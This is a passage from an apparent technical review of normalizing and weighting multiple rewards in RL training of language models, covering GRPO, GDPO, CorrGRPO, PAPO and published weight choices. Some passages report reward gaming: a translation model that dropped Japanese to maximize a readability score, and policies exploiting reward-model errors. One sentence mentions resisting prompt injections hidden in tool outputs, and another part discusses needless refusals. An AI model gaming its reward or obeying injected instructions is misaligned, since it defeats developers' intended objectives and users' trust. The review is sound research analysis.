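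The other settings suggest that the ceiling on the score helped, not only the smaller scale. Near zero, tanh(R/α) has a slope of 1/α, so α = 10 gives the reward model a tenth of the influence that α = 1 does. But α = 10 did worse on the programmed checks than every value from 1 to 4, with 0.77 for geometry and 0.92 for function, when it should have done best if only the slope mattered. With a small α, the preference score stops rising after a few points, and further improvement has to come from the checks. With α = 10, the policy can keep gaining from the preference score for much longer. A run that only divided the score by a constant would help separate the effect of the ceiling from that of the smaller scale.

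Ranks are the most robust to outliers, because the worst response gets the same rank whether it is one point or fifty points below the next. Ranking responses within each prompt also removes the effect of the constant $C(x)$. However, ranking discards the size of the differences between scores, so four safe responses with harmlessness scores of 0.991, 0.992, 0.993 and 0.994 are as far apart in rank as four responses ranging from safe to dangerous.

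### Drift under running statistics

Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow in 2022 using a preference model's scores and a rule model's probabilities. The two had different ranges, so the researchers normalized each with a running mean and standard deviation before adding them. Running statistics require no separate reference sample and adjust as the policy changes, but the objective also changes whenever the standard deviation does.

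Suppose harmlessness scores start with a standard deviation of 1, which falls to 0.1 as training makes nearly every response safe. If the scores are divided by a running estimate of the standard deviation that uses only recent scores, each raw point of harmlessness ends up counting ten times as much as it did at the start. If helpfulness scores still vary as widely as before, the same gain in harmlessness now offsets ten times as large a loss in helpfulness, even though the developer hasn't changed any weights. The remaining differences in harmlessness may also be mostly noise in the reward model. With fixed statistics, the influence of harmlessness would have shrunk as its scores became more alike.

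An average over the whole of training behaves differently. *DCPO* (2025) gives the update for a single reward. After iteration $i$, the cumulative variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{i}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{new}} + (i-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}} + \frac{i-1}{i}(\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}})^2\right)$$

A cumulative standard deviation counts any change in the mean as spread. Suppose the harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 1 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second, and their mean is two points higher in the second half. The cumulative standard deviation ends at 1.23, so harmlessness loses about a fifth of its original weight instead of gaining weight. Two developers who both report "running normalization" may therefore see their weights drift in opposite directions.

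Freezing the statistics after an initial period stops the drift. Another remedy is to set a minimum for the denominator. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which trains agents to plan tasks on phones, sets a minimum for the spread of the total reward so that small differences in efficiency don't produce large updates. It normalizes the total because dividing each component by its own spread would change the effective weights and could change which attempts rank highest.

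### Prompt, batch or dataset

A standard deviation over the whole dataset includes differences between prompts, although only differences between responses to the same prompt influence the policy. Suppose harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each prompt, while the prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of 4. The overall standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5^2+4^2} \approx 4.03$. Dividing by it leaves a standard deviation of only 0.12 within each prompt, an eighth of what the developer intended. The prompt averages may differ only because of the arbitrary constants. Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the standard deviation removes the differences between prompts, but it requires several responses per prompt.

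Many recent projects standardize rewards using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. *AgentEvolver* (2025), a system for training agents, standardizes its reward for the final outcome separately from its reward for individual steps, so that neither dominates through scale alone. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds two bonuses to a main quality reward. It converts each bonus to a z-score within the batch and gives it a weight of 0 or 0.1. At a weight of 0.1, a response one standard deviation above the batch average on a bonus gains 0.1 points. The main reward keeps its raw scale, so the bonus's relative influence still depends on how much the main reward varies. The recipe also adds $10^{-6}$ to the denominator to prevent division by zero, but if a batch's scores differ only by thousandths, standardizing still gives them a standard deviation of almost exactly 1.

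A batch's statistics also depend on which prompts it contains. If most are cooking questions, harmlessness scores may barely vary, and normalization magnifies the small differences between them. In a batch of dangerous requests, harmlessness scores vary widely, so each raw point changes the normalized score less. Small batches add sampling error. With normally distributed scores, the standard deviation estimated from 8 responses is typically off by about 27%, compared with 3% for 512 responses. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a model to choose which language model should answer a question, computes separate statistics for each source dataset. It applies them to the advantages instead of the rewards, so that datasets with large or variable rewards don't dominate.

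Normalizing scores within each prompt removes the arbitrary constants and keeps the differences between responses that influence the policy. *DARC* (2026) does this for several reward models when choosing among finished responses, so it needs all the candidates before it can give any of them a final score. The drawback of normalizing this way is that scores get the same spread on every prompt, even when the responses are equally good.

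*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. When true quality hardly varies, dividing the scores by their standard deviation mostly enlarges the noise. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses in experiments with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. The experiments used a single reward and updates based on groups of responses, but the same arithmetic applies to each term of a weighted sum.

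### Equal spread and equal importance

Giving two rewards the same spread is a choice of weights. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a summarization model on a preference score and a per-token length penalty. The ordinary sum needs a coefficient α to convert tokens into preference points, and they had to search for it. Their method replaces each reward with the negative squared distance between the response's score and a demonstration's score, rescales the results to a common spread (whitening) and adds them. This avoids the need to tune α, as they say, but it still treats one standard deviation of mismatch in length as equal to one in preference score.

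Dividing each reward by its standard deviation to give them all equal spread can distort priorities when failures are rare. Suppose a rule-checking reward is 0 for a compliant response and −1 for a violation. If 50% of the reference policy's responses break the rule, the standard deviation is 0.5, and after division a violation lowers the reward by 2 points. If 0.1% of responses break it, the standard deviation is 0.032 and a violation lowers the reward by 32 points. The penalty depends on how rare the violation is, regardless of how much harm it does, so a formatting lapse in 0.1% of responses would be penalized sixteen times as heavily as a dangerous mistake in 50% of them.

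Normalization can also remove useful information about uncertainty. In the earlier example, annotators agreed 90% of the time about helpfulness and 60% about humor, which gave gaps of 2.2 and 0.4 points. Dividing each model's scores by their spread would make the gaps about equal. If annotators disagreed about humor because tastes differ or the responses differed little in humor, the small gap was appropriate, and normalization gives weak evidence too much influence. If they disagreed because they were careless, the small gap understated a real difference, and normalization partly corrects it. The developer can't tell which explanation is right from the comparisons alone and needs other evidence, such as repeated labels from more careful annotators.

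Rescaling also does not correct a reward model's mistakes. Linear rescaling preserves the model's ranking of every pair of responses to a prompt, including the pairs it ranks wrongly. A model that overrates long answers will still overrate them, and if its raw scores had a small spread, normalization increases that error's influence on the policy.

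## Should rewards be normalized before or after they are added in group-based training?

GRPO already normalizes scores within each prompt by dividing by the spread of the scores in a group of responses. With several rewards, a developer can either normalize the total or normalize each reward separately before adding them. The two orders can update the policy in different directions.

### The two orders

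Let the policy write $G$ responses to a prompt, and let $r_{i,j}$ be the score of response $j$ on reward $i$. The usual practice is to add first. The total is $R_j = \sum_i w_i r_{i,j}$, and GRPO's advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the $G$ responses. All of them share one denominator, so the division changes neither their ranking nor the exchange rate between rewards. It changes only how strongly each prompt affects the policy. If the KL penalty is a separate term, dividing the advantages by a prompt's standard deviation is like multiplying β by that standard deviation for that prompt.

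Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results with weights:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}, \qquad A_j = \sum_i w_i A_{i,j}$$

A final step subtracts the mean of $A_j$ and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over every response in the training batch. Without it, updates would grow as developers added rewards, since the sum of $n$ uncorrelated terms with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. Liu and colleagues found that runs without this step occasionally failed to converge.

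Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues published the same idea four months earlier in *MO-GRPO* (2025), without weights or the batch step. They calculated each reward's correlation with the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, adding first gives each reward a correlation equal to its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For example, two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 get correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 when they are added first, and 0.71 each when they are normalized first.

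Their translation experiment shows how the imbalance can affect training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they added the rewards first, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The readability score penalizes difficult Japanese words, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it rewrote an English sentence in simpler English and scored 0.99 for readability. When they normalized the rewards separately, both scores rose slightly. GPT-4o-mini then preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% when the rewards were added first.

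### Two responses and two rewards

GDPO's main argument concerns information that the summed version loses. Take two responses to one prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, with equal weights. The table uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by $G-1$, as the figures in Liu and colleagues imply. (Dividing by $G$ would give 1 and 2 in place of 0.71 and 1.41.)

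| Case | Totals | Advantages, adding first | Advantages, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second response wins on one reward, tie on the other | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Second response wins on both rewards | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Each response wins on one reward | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing gives deviations of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71 in the first row. Both are twice as large in the second row, so dividing one by the other gives the same advantages. Normalizing each reward first gives the response that scores higher on both rewards twice the advantage of the response that scores higher on only one. The batch step divides every advantage by the same number, so it preserves this ratio.

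The gap between the two methods widens in larger groups. With four responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, there are 7 possible sets of advantages when the rewards are added first and 14 when they are normalized first, by a hand count that ignores the order of the responses. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives 10. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern as the number of responses or rewards increases.

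More distinct values are not necessarily better, though. Suppose two of the four responses have a total of 1 and the other two have 0. GDPO gives the two successful responses an advantage of 0.87 if they succeed on the same reward, and 1.00 if they succeed on different rewards. It gives a success more weight when fewer responses achieve it, which a developer may or may not want.

One of the paper's examples is also wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would give nonzero advantages to three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each reward's normalized scores are nonzero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights.

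### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the two orders on three kinds of task. For tool calling, they trained Qwen2.5 models with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1, generating four responses per prompt and averaging results over five runs. For math, they gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, with 16 responses per prompt. For programming, they rewarded passing tests, running without errors, and, for solutions that passed every test, staying within the length limit.

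| Task and model | Accuracy, adding first | Accuracy, normalizing first | Other measure, adding first | Other measure, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% correct format | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% correct format | 82.2% |
| AIME math, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% |
| AIME math, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% |
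| AIME math, Qwen3 4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% too long | 0.1% |
| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 65.6% | 65.6% | 19.3% too long | 15.8% |

Compared with adding the rewards first, normalizing them first raised accuracy most on AIME, a competition for strong high school students. On easier math benchmarks, the two larger models were sometimes slightly more accurate when the rewards were added first. All three models were less accurate on AIME after either kind of training than before, although the smallest lost only 0.4 points under GDPO, which normalizes first. Before training, 71% to 92% of the models' AIME responses exceeded the length limit, and shortening them reduced accuracy.

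Changing the weights had surprisingly little effect. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B math model's AIME responses were too long, whether rewards were normalized before or after they were added. The rate clearly increased only at 0.25. The length reward was easy to satisfy; the 1.5B model earned nearly the maximum within about 100 steps. Once every response to a prompt is short enough, the length reward no longer affects training on that prompt, whatever its weight. Awarding the length reward only to correct answers had a larger effect than changing its weight. Under GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

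### Dropping the division

Division by the standard deviation can hide the difference between winning on one reward and winning on two, but leaving it out may not be enough to fix training. Some projects already leave it out of GRPO for other reasons. When Liu and colleagues did so on tool calling with the 1.5B model, the correctness reward rose about as much as under GDPO, but the model produced correctly formatted output 0% of the time, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO.

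A likely explanation is that the two rewards have different ranges. A pair of responses that differ only in format gets raw advantages of ±0.5, whereas a pair at opposite ends of the correctness scale gets ±3. With the division, both pairs get ±0.71, so the model can learn format just as strongly from prompts on which the responses are equally correct. Without the division, the correctness reward dominates the batch.

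*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a more general reason to divide by the standard deviation. The variance of a prompt's rewards estimates how sharply the policy gradient changes around the current policy, so the division adapts the step size. On two sets of math problems, it helped most in the middle of training, when the variance was moderate and different prompts' gradients had little in common. The gains were smaller early on, and later they stopped growing. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the division enlarges noise when responses have almost equal true quality, because rewards from a program that checks math answers contain much less of that noise than scores from a learned reward model.

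### Covariance in the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, looked more closely at the denominator when rewards are added first. If each reward already includes its weight, has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and correlates with reward $k$ by $\rho_{ik}$, the total's variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<k} \sigma_i \sigma_k \rho_{ik}$$

The denominator therefore depends on how the rewards are correlated. Two rewards with a standard deviation of 1 give a total with a standard deviation of 1.41 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.2 if their correlation is −0.98. In the second case, a total 0.2 above the group mean gets an advantage of 1, even though that difference may be mostly noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason for normalizing each reward first.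 Under GDPO, the two normalized rewards nearly cancel, and the prompt has little influence because the final denominator comes from the whole batch.

Hu and colleagues regard the adjustment itself as useful, since it reduces updates when rewards move together and enlarges them when they don't. They object to the influence of scale. In their example with four responses and three rewards, the first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, but the third varies so much more that its variance makes up 91% of the total's. The strong correlation between the small rewards hardly affects the denominator. Their correction replaces each covariance with a correlation:

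$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_k \rho_{ik}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage grows by a factor of 1.7.

The numerator stays the same. Hu and colleagues show that their method changes only the size of each prompt's update and keeps the developer's weights. It can't correct an imbalance in those weights, so the third reward still largely determines which responses the update favors. With a single reward, the new denominator is 1, so the division has no effect. The correction can also make the denominator too small. If two rewards have standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a correlation of −0.98, GRPO divides by 1.04 and CorrGRPO by 0.2.

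The reported results are nevertheless good. Hu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with seven rewards for code. Averaged over four benchmarks, models trained with CorrGRPO solved between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points more problems than those trained with GRPO, and between 1.0 and 2.6 more than those trained with GDPO. The 7B model solved 24.1% of the held-out LeetCode problems with CorrGRPO, 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO. However, only 80.7% of its programs ran without errors with CorrGRPO, compared with 85.5% with GRPO.

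On tool calling, CorrGRPO's gains over GRPO in completely correct calls on the dataset's own test set were 1.4 to 4.2 points, or only about one to three of its 80 examples. In a third experiment, agents had to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On one benchmark not used in training, attacks succeeded 5.5% to 8.0% of the time with CorrGRPO and 8.8% to 13.9% with GRPO. Hu and colleagues did not report GDPO results for either task.

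### When a reward barely varies

Separate normalization can magnify trivial differences between scores, a weakness that is hard to see with GDPO's largely pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose a harmlessness model scores four responses 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. Their standard deviation is 0.005, so the normalized scores are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would normalize to the same values, so a difference of 0.01, which may be an accident of wording, counts as much as the difference between one safe answer and three dangerous ones.

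If the developer adds the rewards first, ordinary variation in helpfulness enlarges the denominator, and the difference of 0.01 has almost no effect. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the underlying problem exists for GRPO with one reward. All else equal, the expected squared error in a prompt's gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward on that prompt. GDPO performs the same division for each reward, so any reward can add this noise.

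Developers usually add a small constant to the denominator, and Chen and colleagues rely on it to stabilize a reward that barely varies within a group. The constant has to be large enough to shrink the scores noticeably. In the harmlessness example, a constant of 0.05 would reduce the fourth response's normalized score from 1.5 to 0.14. But to choose the constant, developers need to know how large a meaningful difference is, which is part of what automatic normalization was supposed to avoid.

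### An exchange rate for every prompt

Normalizing rewards before adding them is equivalent to giving reward $i$ the weight $w_i/\sigma_i(x)$ on prompt $x$, where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the standard deviation of its scores on that prompt. The relative weight of two rewards therefore differs between prompts and changes during training.

For example, suppose correctness and length have equal weights, and a group has 16 answers to a math problem. Eight are correct, and only one, a correct answer, is too long. The long correct answer and the short wrong ones each have a raw total of one point. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the long correct answer 0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, or −2.78 in total. A short wrong answer gets −0.97 and 0.25, or −0.72. Training therefore pushes against the long correct answer much more strongly than against a short wrong one, because being too long is rarer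 in this group than being wrong. If eight answers had been too long, the penalties for length and wrongness would have been equal, and the tie would have remained.

This effect may partly explain why GDPO controls length well. Rare violations receive large penalties, and in the math experiments GDPO left very few overlong answers.

With pass-or-fail rewards, we can write down what GDPO optimizes instead of a weighted sum. Let $p_i(x)$ be the policy's pass rate on reward $i$. Leaving aside the batch step and the KL penalty, and assuming many responses per prompt, the average update follows the gradient of

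$$\sum_i w_i \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_i(x)}$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the reciprocal of the reward's standard deviation. A weighted sum would have $p_i(x)$ in place of the arcsine. By this measure, improving one reward's pass rate from 98% to 100% is worth seven times as much as improving another's from 50% to 52%.

Adding the rewards before normalizing them also gives some prompts larger updates than others. But the update on each prompt still increases the same weighted sum, and a policy that could treat every prompt separately would move towards the response with the highest weighted sum.

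### Giving one reward priority

*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao et al., 2026) addresses cases like the long correct answer, in which a secondary reward outweighs a more important one. Giving the secondary reward a smaller weight makes this less frequent but cannot rule it out, because a rare failure can still produce a large normalized score.

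Their method, PAPO, normalizes a primary and an auxiliary reward separately to get $A_{\text{pri}}$ and $A_{\text{aux}}$. If both have the same sign, it adds them, multiplying the auxiliary one by a strength α. If they conflict, it uses

$$A = A_{\text{pri}}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|+\varepsilon}\right)\right]$$

The bracket is always positive, so the auxiliary reward can shrink the primary advantage almost to zero but cannot change its sign. In the math example with α = 1, the long correct answer now gets about 0.001 instead of −2.78, so it ranks above the short wrong answers, which still get −0.72.

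PAPO then subtracts the group's mean again, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge can change signs. In the example the mean is 0.17, so the long correct answer ends slightly below zero. They prove only that a response above average on the primary reward stays ahead of any response below average on it. They report that PAPO had the best primary scores among the methods they compared, and competitive or better auxiliary scores, in both GRPO and PPO. For PPO, they apply the rule to each token and train separate value estimates for the two rewards.

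PAPO suits correctness and brevity better than helpfulness and harmlessness, because a developer may not want either of the latter two to take priority in every case. It also normalizes the primary reward on its own, so if that reward barely varies, its noise can outweigh a real difference in the auxiliary reward.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Joarder and colleagues tested the order of normalization on math problems by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model both ways, with the same prompts, random seeds and other settings. The rewards were the model's agreement with itself and its confidence. Accuracy on grade-school problems peaked at 73.0% when they normalized the rewards before adding them and at 69.4% when they added them first. By step 280 the gap was much wider, with accuracies of 67.2% and 46.5%.

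*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect in a test on image captions. A language model scored each caption from 0 to 1 for precision, coverage of a reference caption, and writing quality. Normalizing these rewards separately before adding them raised a 3B model's score on a benchmark of accuracy and completeness from 43.3 to 52.0. Adding them first lowered the score to 38.0 and made the captions shorter, which suggests that the model may have been avoiding errors by describing less.

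Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to adding rewards before normalizing them, which cannot distinguish responses with the same total. This is a weak objection to a weighted sum, since the developer who sets the weights has declared such responses equally good. Their proof that separate normalization can distinguish them assumes that every reward varies within the group, and it doesn't address whether that variation is meaningful or only noise. The normalization is GDPO's, including the weights and the batch step, applied to continuous scores.

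Other comparisons found smaller differences. Chen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images and found that GDPO was about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average. In the code experiments by Hu and colleagues, the two methods' averages differed by less than 0.2 points for three of the four models, and GDPO's average was 1.6 points higher for the largest.

Much of the evidence for normalizing first may only show that better weights help. When Joarder and colleagues added the rewards first, they in effect gave confidence at least ten times the weight of agreement. Dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation might have corrected this imbalance without changing the rewards' relative weights from prompt to prompt. The math experiments by Liu and colleagues are a better test of the order, because both rewards ranged from 0 to 1 and they tried four length weights with each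 method. GDPO, which normalizes first, still gave the better balance of accuracy and length.

### Which order to use

Adding first is better when the weights express a real exchange rate that should hold for every prompt. It is also safer with learned reward models whose scores often differ only by noise. Before adding the rewards, the developer should put them on a common scale by dividing each by its own standard deviation, calculated within prompts and pooled over many of them. GRPO's later division affects only the size of each prompt's update, although a floor on the denominator is sensible if the rewards often conflict.

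Normalizing rewards before adding them is better for pass-or-fail checks with very different success rates, or when the scales are unknown and drifting and the developer mainly wants to keep any reward from being ignored. The weights then describe each reward's influence within a group of responses, not how much of one reward is worth giving up for another. The developer should monitor how often each reward is nearly constant and how heavily training penalizes rare failures.

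## How do developers choose the weights?

After putting the rewards on a common scale, developers still have to make two decisions to choose the weights. The first is a value judgment about how the finished model should behave, such as how many harmless requests it may refuse in order to refuse nearly all dangerous ones. The second is a technical decision about which weights produce that behavior with particular reward models, prompts and training settings. Two teams that want the same behavior may need very different weights because their reward models' scores have different spreads.

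### Weights that developers have published

Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. The weights alone don't determine each reward's share of the total, because the policy received the rewards at different frequencies. It received +1 or −1 for relevance after every clause and for accuracy after every sentence, but only one completeness score for the whole answer. Making a correct sentence false therefore lowered the weighted sum by 1, and making a relevant clause irrelevant lowered it by 0.6, but an answer usually has more clauses than sentences.

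For *Llama 2*, Meta scored each response with either a safety model or a helpfulness model, rather than a weighted sum of the two. It used the safety score if developers had tagged the prompt as one that might draw unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. On an untagged prompt, training would have rewarded those responses for helpfulness alone.

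The rule makes the reward jump at the threshold. Meta converted each score $s$ to $\log(s/(1-s))$ and then standardized it. Before standardization, a response to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets 2.2 if its safety score is 0.16 and −1.8 if its safety score is 0.14. A useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.9 at a safety score of 0.16 and −1.8 at 0.14, so becoming slightly less safe raises its reward.

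*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a plain sum of rewards. The developers first trained a version called R1-Zero on two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between set markers. R1-Zero tended to mix Chinese and English, so for R1 they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, with a coefficient of 1. This reward slightly lowered performance in tests, but they kept it because people find the result easier to read.

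DeepSeek gave its rewards for correctness, format and language equal coefficients, but they did not have equal influence, because GRPO normalizes the total reward across the answers to each problem. If all 16 answers to a problem are correct and well formatted, but half are only 98% in the intended language, the advantages are as large as if half the answers had been wrong.

For general prompts, DeepSeek avoided having to weight helpfulness against safety by sorting the prompts into two sets, one scored only by a helpfulness reward model and the other only by a safety reward model. A safe but useless refusal could therefore score well on a safety prompt. The developers used these models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead the policy to exploit their errors. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says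 they were also left until late because the model's reasoning had to be solid first.

Even a published coefficient may not reveal the real trade-off. An outsider learns little from a coefficient of 1 on a learned helpfulness score without knowing how widely the scores vary. With *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI researchers Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) published code for fitting safety weights, but the content policy they included is an example that they say does not reflect any real one.

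### Tuning by hand

The simplest way to choose the weights is to try several combinations. The developer fixes one weight, picks a few values for each of the others, and trains a policy for every combination. A judge not used in training then scores the policies' answers to held-out prompts, and the developer chooses the policy with the most acceptable balance. With three values for each remaining weight, three rewards take 9 training runs and five rewards take 81. Trying three values of β as well triples both numbers.

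Wu and colleagues varied only the relevance weight and left the other two at 0.5 and 0.3. The first two results columns show the share of clauses and sentences in which the reward models detected no error.

| Relevance weight | Relevant clauses | Accurate sentences | Completeness score | Length (middle setting = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 76 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 100 |
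| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 111 |

A higher relevance weight made answers shorter and less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model penalized background material from the source passages, so the policy used the passages less. Removing the relevance reward made answers 76% longer than with all three rewards, and the policy copied large parts of the passages.

Developers still have to decide which row is best after seeing the judge's results. The middle setting had the highest ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, but the three scores ranged only from 48.7 to 49.9. A developer might reasonably choose the bottom row for a medical service and the top row for a voice assistant. If the developer instead relies on a single overall score from the judge, the trade-off depends on how the judge weighs the different qualities.

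Short trial runs can mislead developers. In these experiments, relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose, so a developer who compared settings at step 250 would have seen a temporary balance. Testing many settings on the benchmark used to report results is also risky because information about the test leaks into the choice of settings, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCORE*.

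### Why weights rarely transfer

A weight that works in one project rarely works in another. The most obvious reason is that reward models score on different scales. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for examining reward models, compared how far apart two publicly available models, Skywork and ArmoRM, scored pairs of responses. The gap was typically 4 to 10 points for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A developer who replaced Skywork with ArmoRM and kept the same weight would cut that reward's influence about a hundredfold.

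The KL penalty differs between projects too. Meta set β to 0.01 for its two smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, and DeepSeek set it to 0.001. According to the closed-form solution, the same weighted score has an effect ten times as strong at 0.001 as at 0.01. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such rounds. If training had converged in each round, the weighted score would have counted 26 times.

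The mix of training prompts also shifts the balance, as it did for Sparrow. When Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, they found a clear trade-off between unsafe answers and needless refusals. They also found that adding more self-harm conversations to the mix improved the model's poor handling of them without worsening the other safety measures.

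### Fitting weights to overall preferences

Instead of training many policies, a developer can infer the weights from people's overall choices. The reward models stay fixed, and the difference between two responses' weighted scores predicts which one people prefer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_i w_i\,[r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)]\right)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of a single learned score. Fitting it is a logistic regression with one coefficient per reward and no constant term. Suppose the fitted weights are 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. A response that is one point more helpful and one point less harmless than another should then win 73% of comparisons. If it is one point more helpful but two points less harmless, it should win 50%, so the ratio of the weights gives the exchange rate at which people are evenly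 split.

If annotators choose carelessly, all the weights shrink together and the exchange rate between rewards stays about the same. An inaccurate reward model is a bigger problem because the fit shrinks mainly that model's weight. In an ordinary linear regression with independent rewards, measurement noise with the same variance as the true quality halves the coefficient. A small weight on harmlessness may therefore mean that people cared little about harm, or that the harmlessness model measured it badly. The small weight is right for predicting choices in either case, but using it to train a policy could be dangerous if people did care.

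When two rewards overlap, their individual weights are uncertain. If the score differences on the two rewards have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times what it would be with uncorrelated rewards. The data may be enough to estimate the combined weight well, but not how to split it between the two rewards. An inaccurate split does no harm while the rewards agree, but training may lead the model to produce responses on which they disagree.

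### Fitting weights to a written policy

Mu and colleagues fitted weights to rankings derived from written rules instead of people's choices. For a request for malware, for example, a short plain refusal ranks above a judgmental refusal, which ranks above an answer that complies. They described each response with features $\phi_i$, most of them another language model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement is true, such as "the response contains an apology". Five more features gave the probabilities that the response belonged to classes ranging from ideal to disallowed. The total reward was

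$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To get ranked examples, they had a language model write four responses of chosen quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. They then chose the weights that minimized the average of

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\right)$$

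over all ranked pairs. A pair adds nothing to this loss once the better response leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model prefers a malware program to a refusal by 5 points, the rules have to favor the refusal by 6. The weights thus adapt to the helpfulness model's scale, and a new helpfulness model calls for a new fit. That takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The developer can also check, before any reinforcement learning, how often the total reward ranks held-out responses correctly.

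They compared the fitted weights with a set chosen by hand, which gave 1 point to an ideal response, −1 to a disallowed one and values in between to the other classes. They also tried ten times the hand-set weights. The table includes a policy trained without the rules, on a reward model fitted partly to human safety comparisons. (The headings for the first two measures appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix; the order here fits its discussion of the results.)

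| Reward | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the three sets of rule weights differed by about one point, roughly the size of the standard errors. Fitting the weights changed the balance between safety and usefulness without clearly improving it, but it did improve style. Under the smaller hand-set weights, an ideal refusal scored only two thirds of a point higher than a slightly flawed one, which was probably too little to outweigh differences in the helpfulness model's scores.

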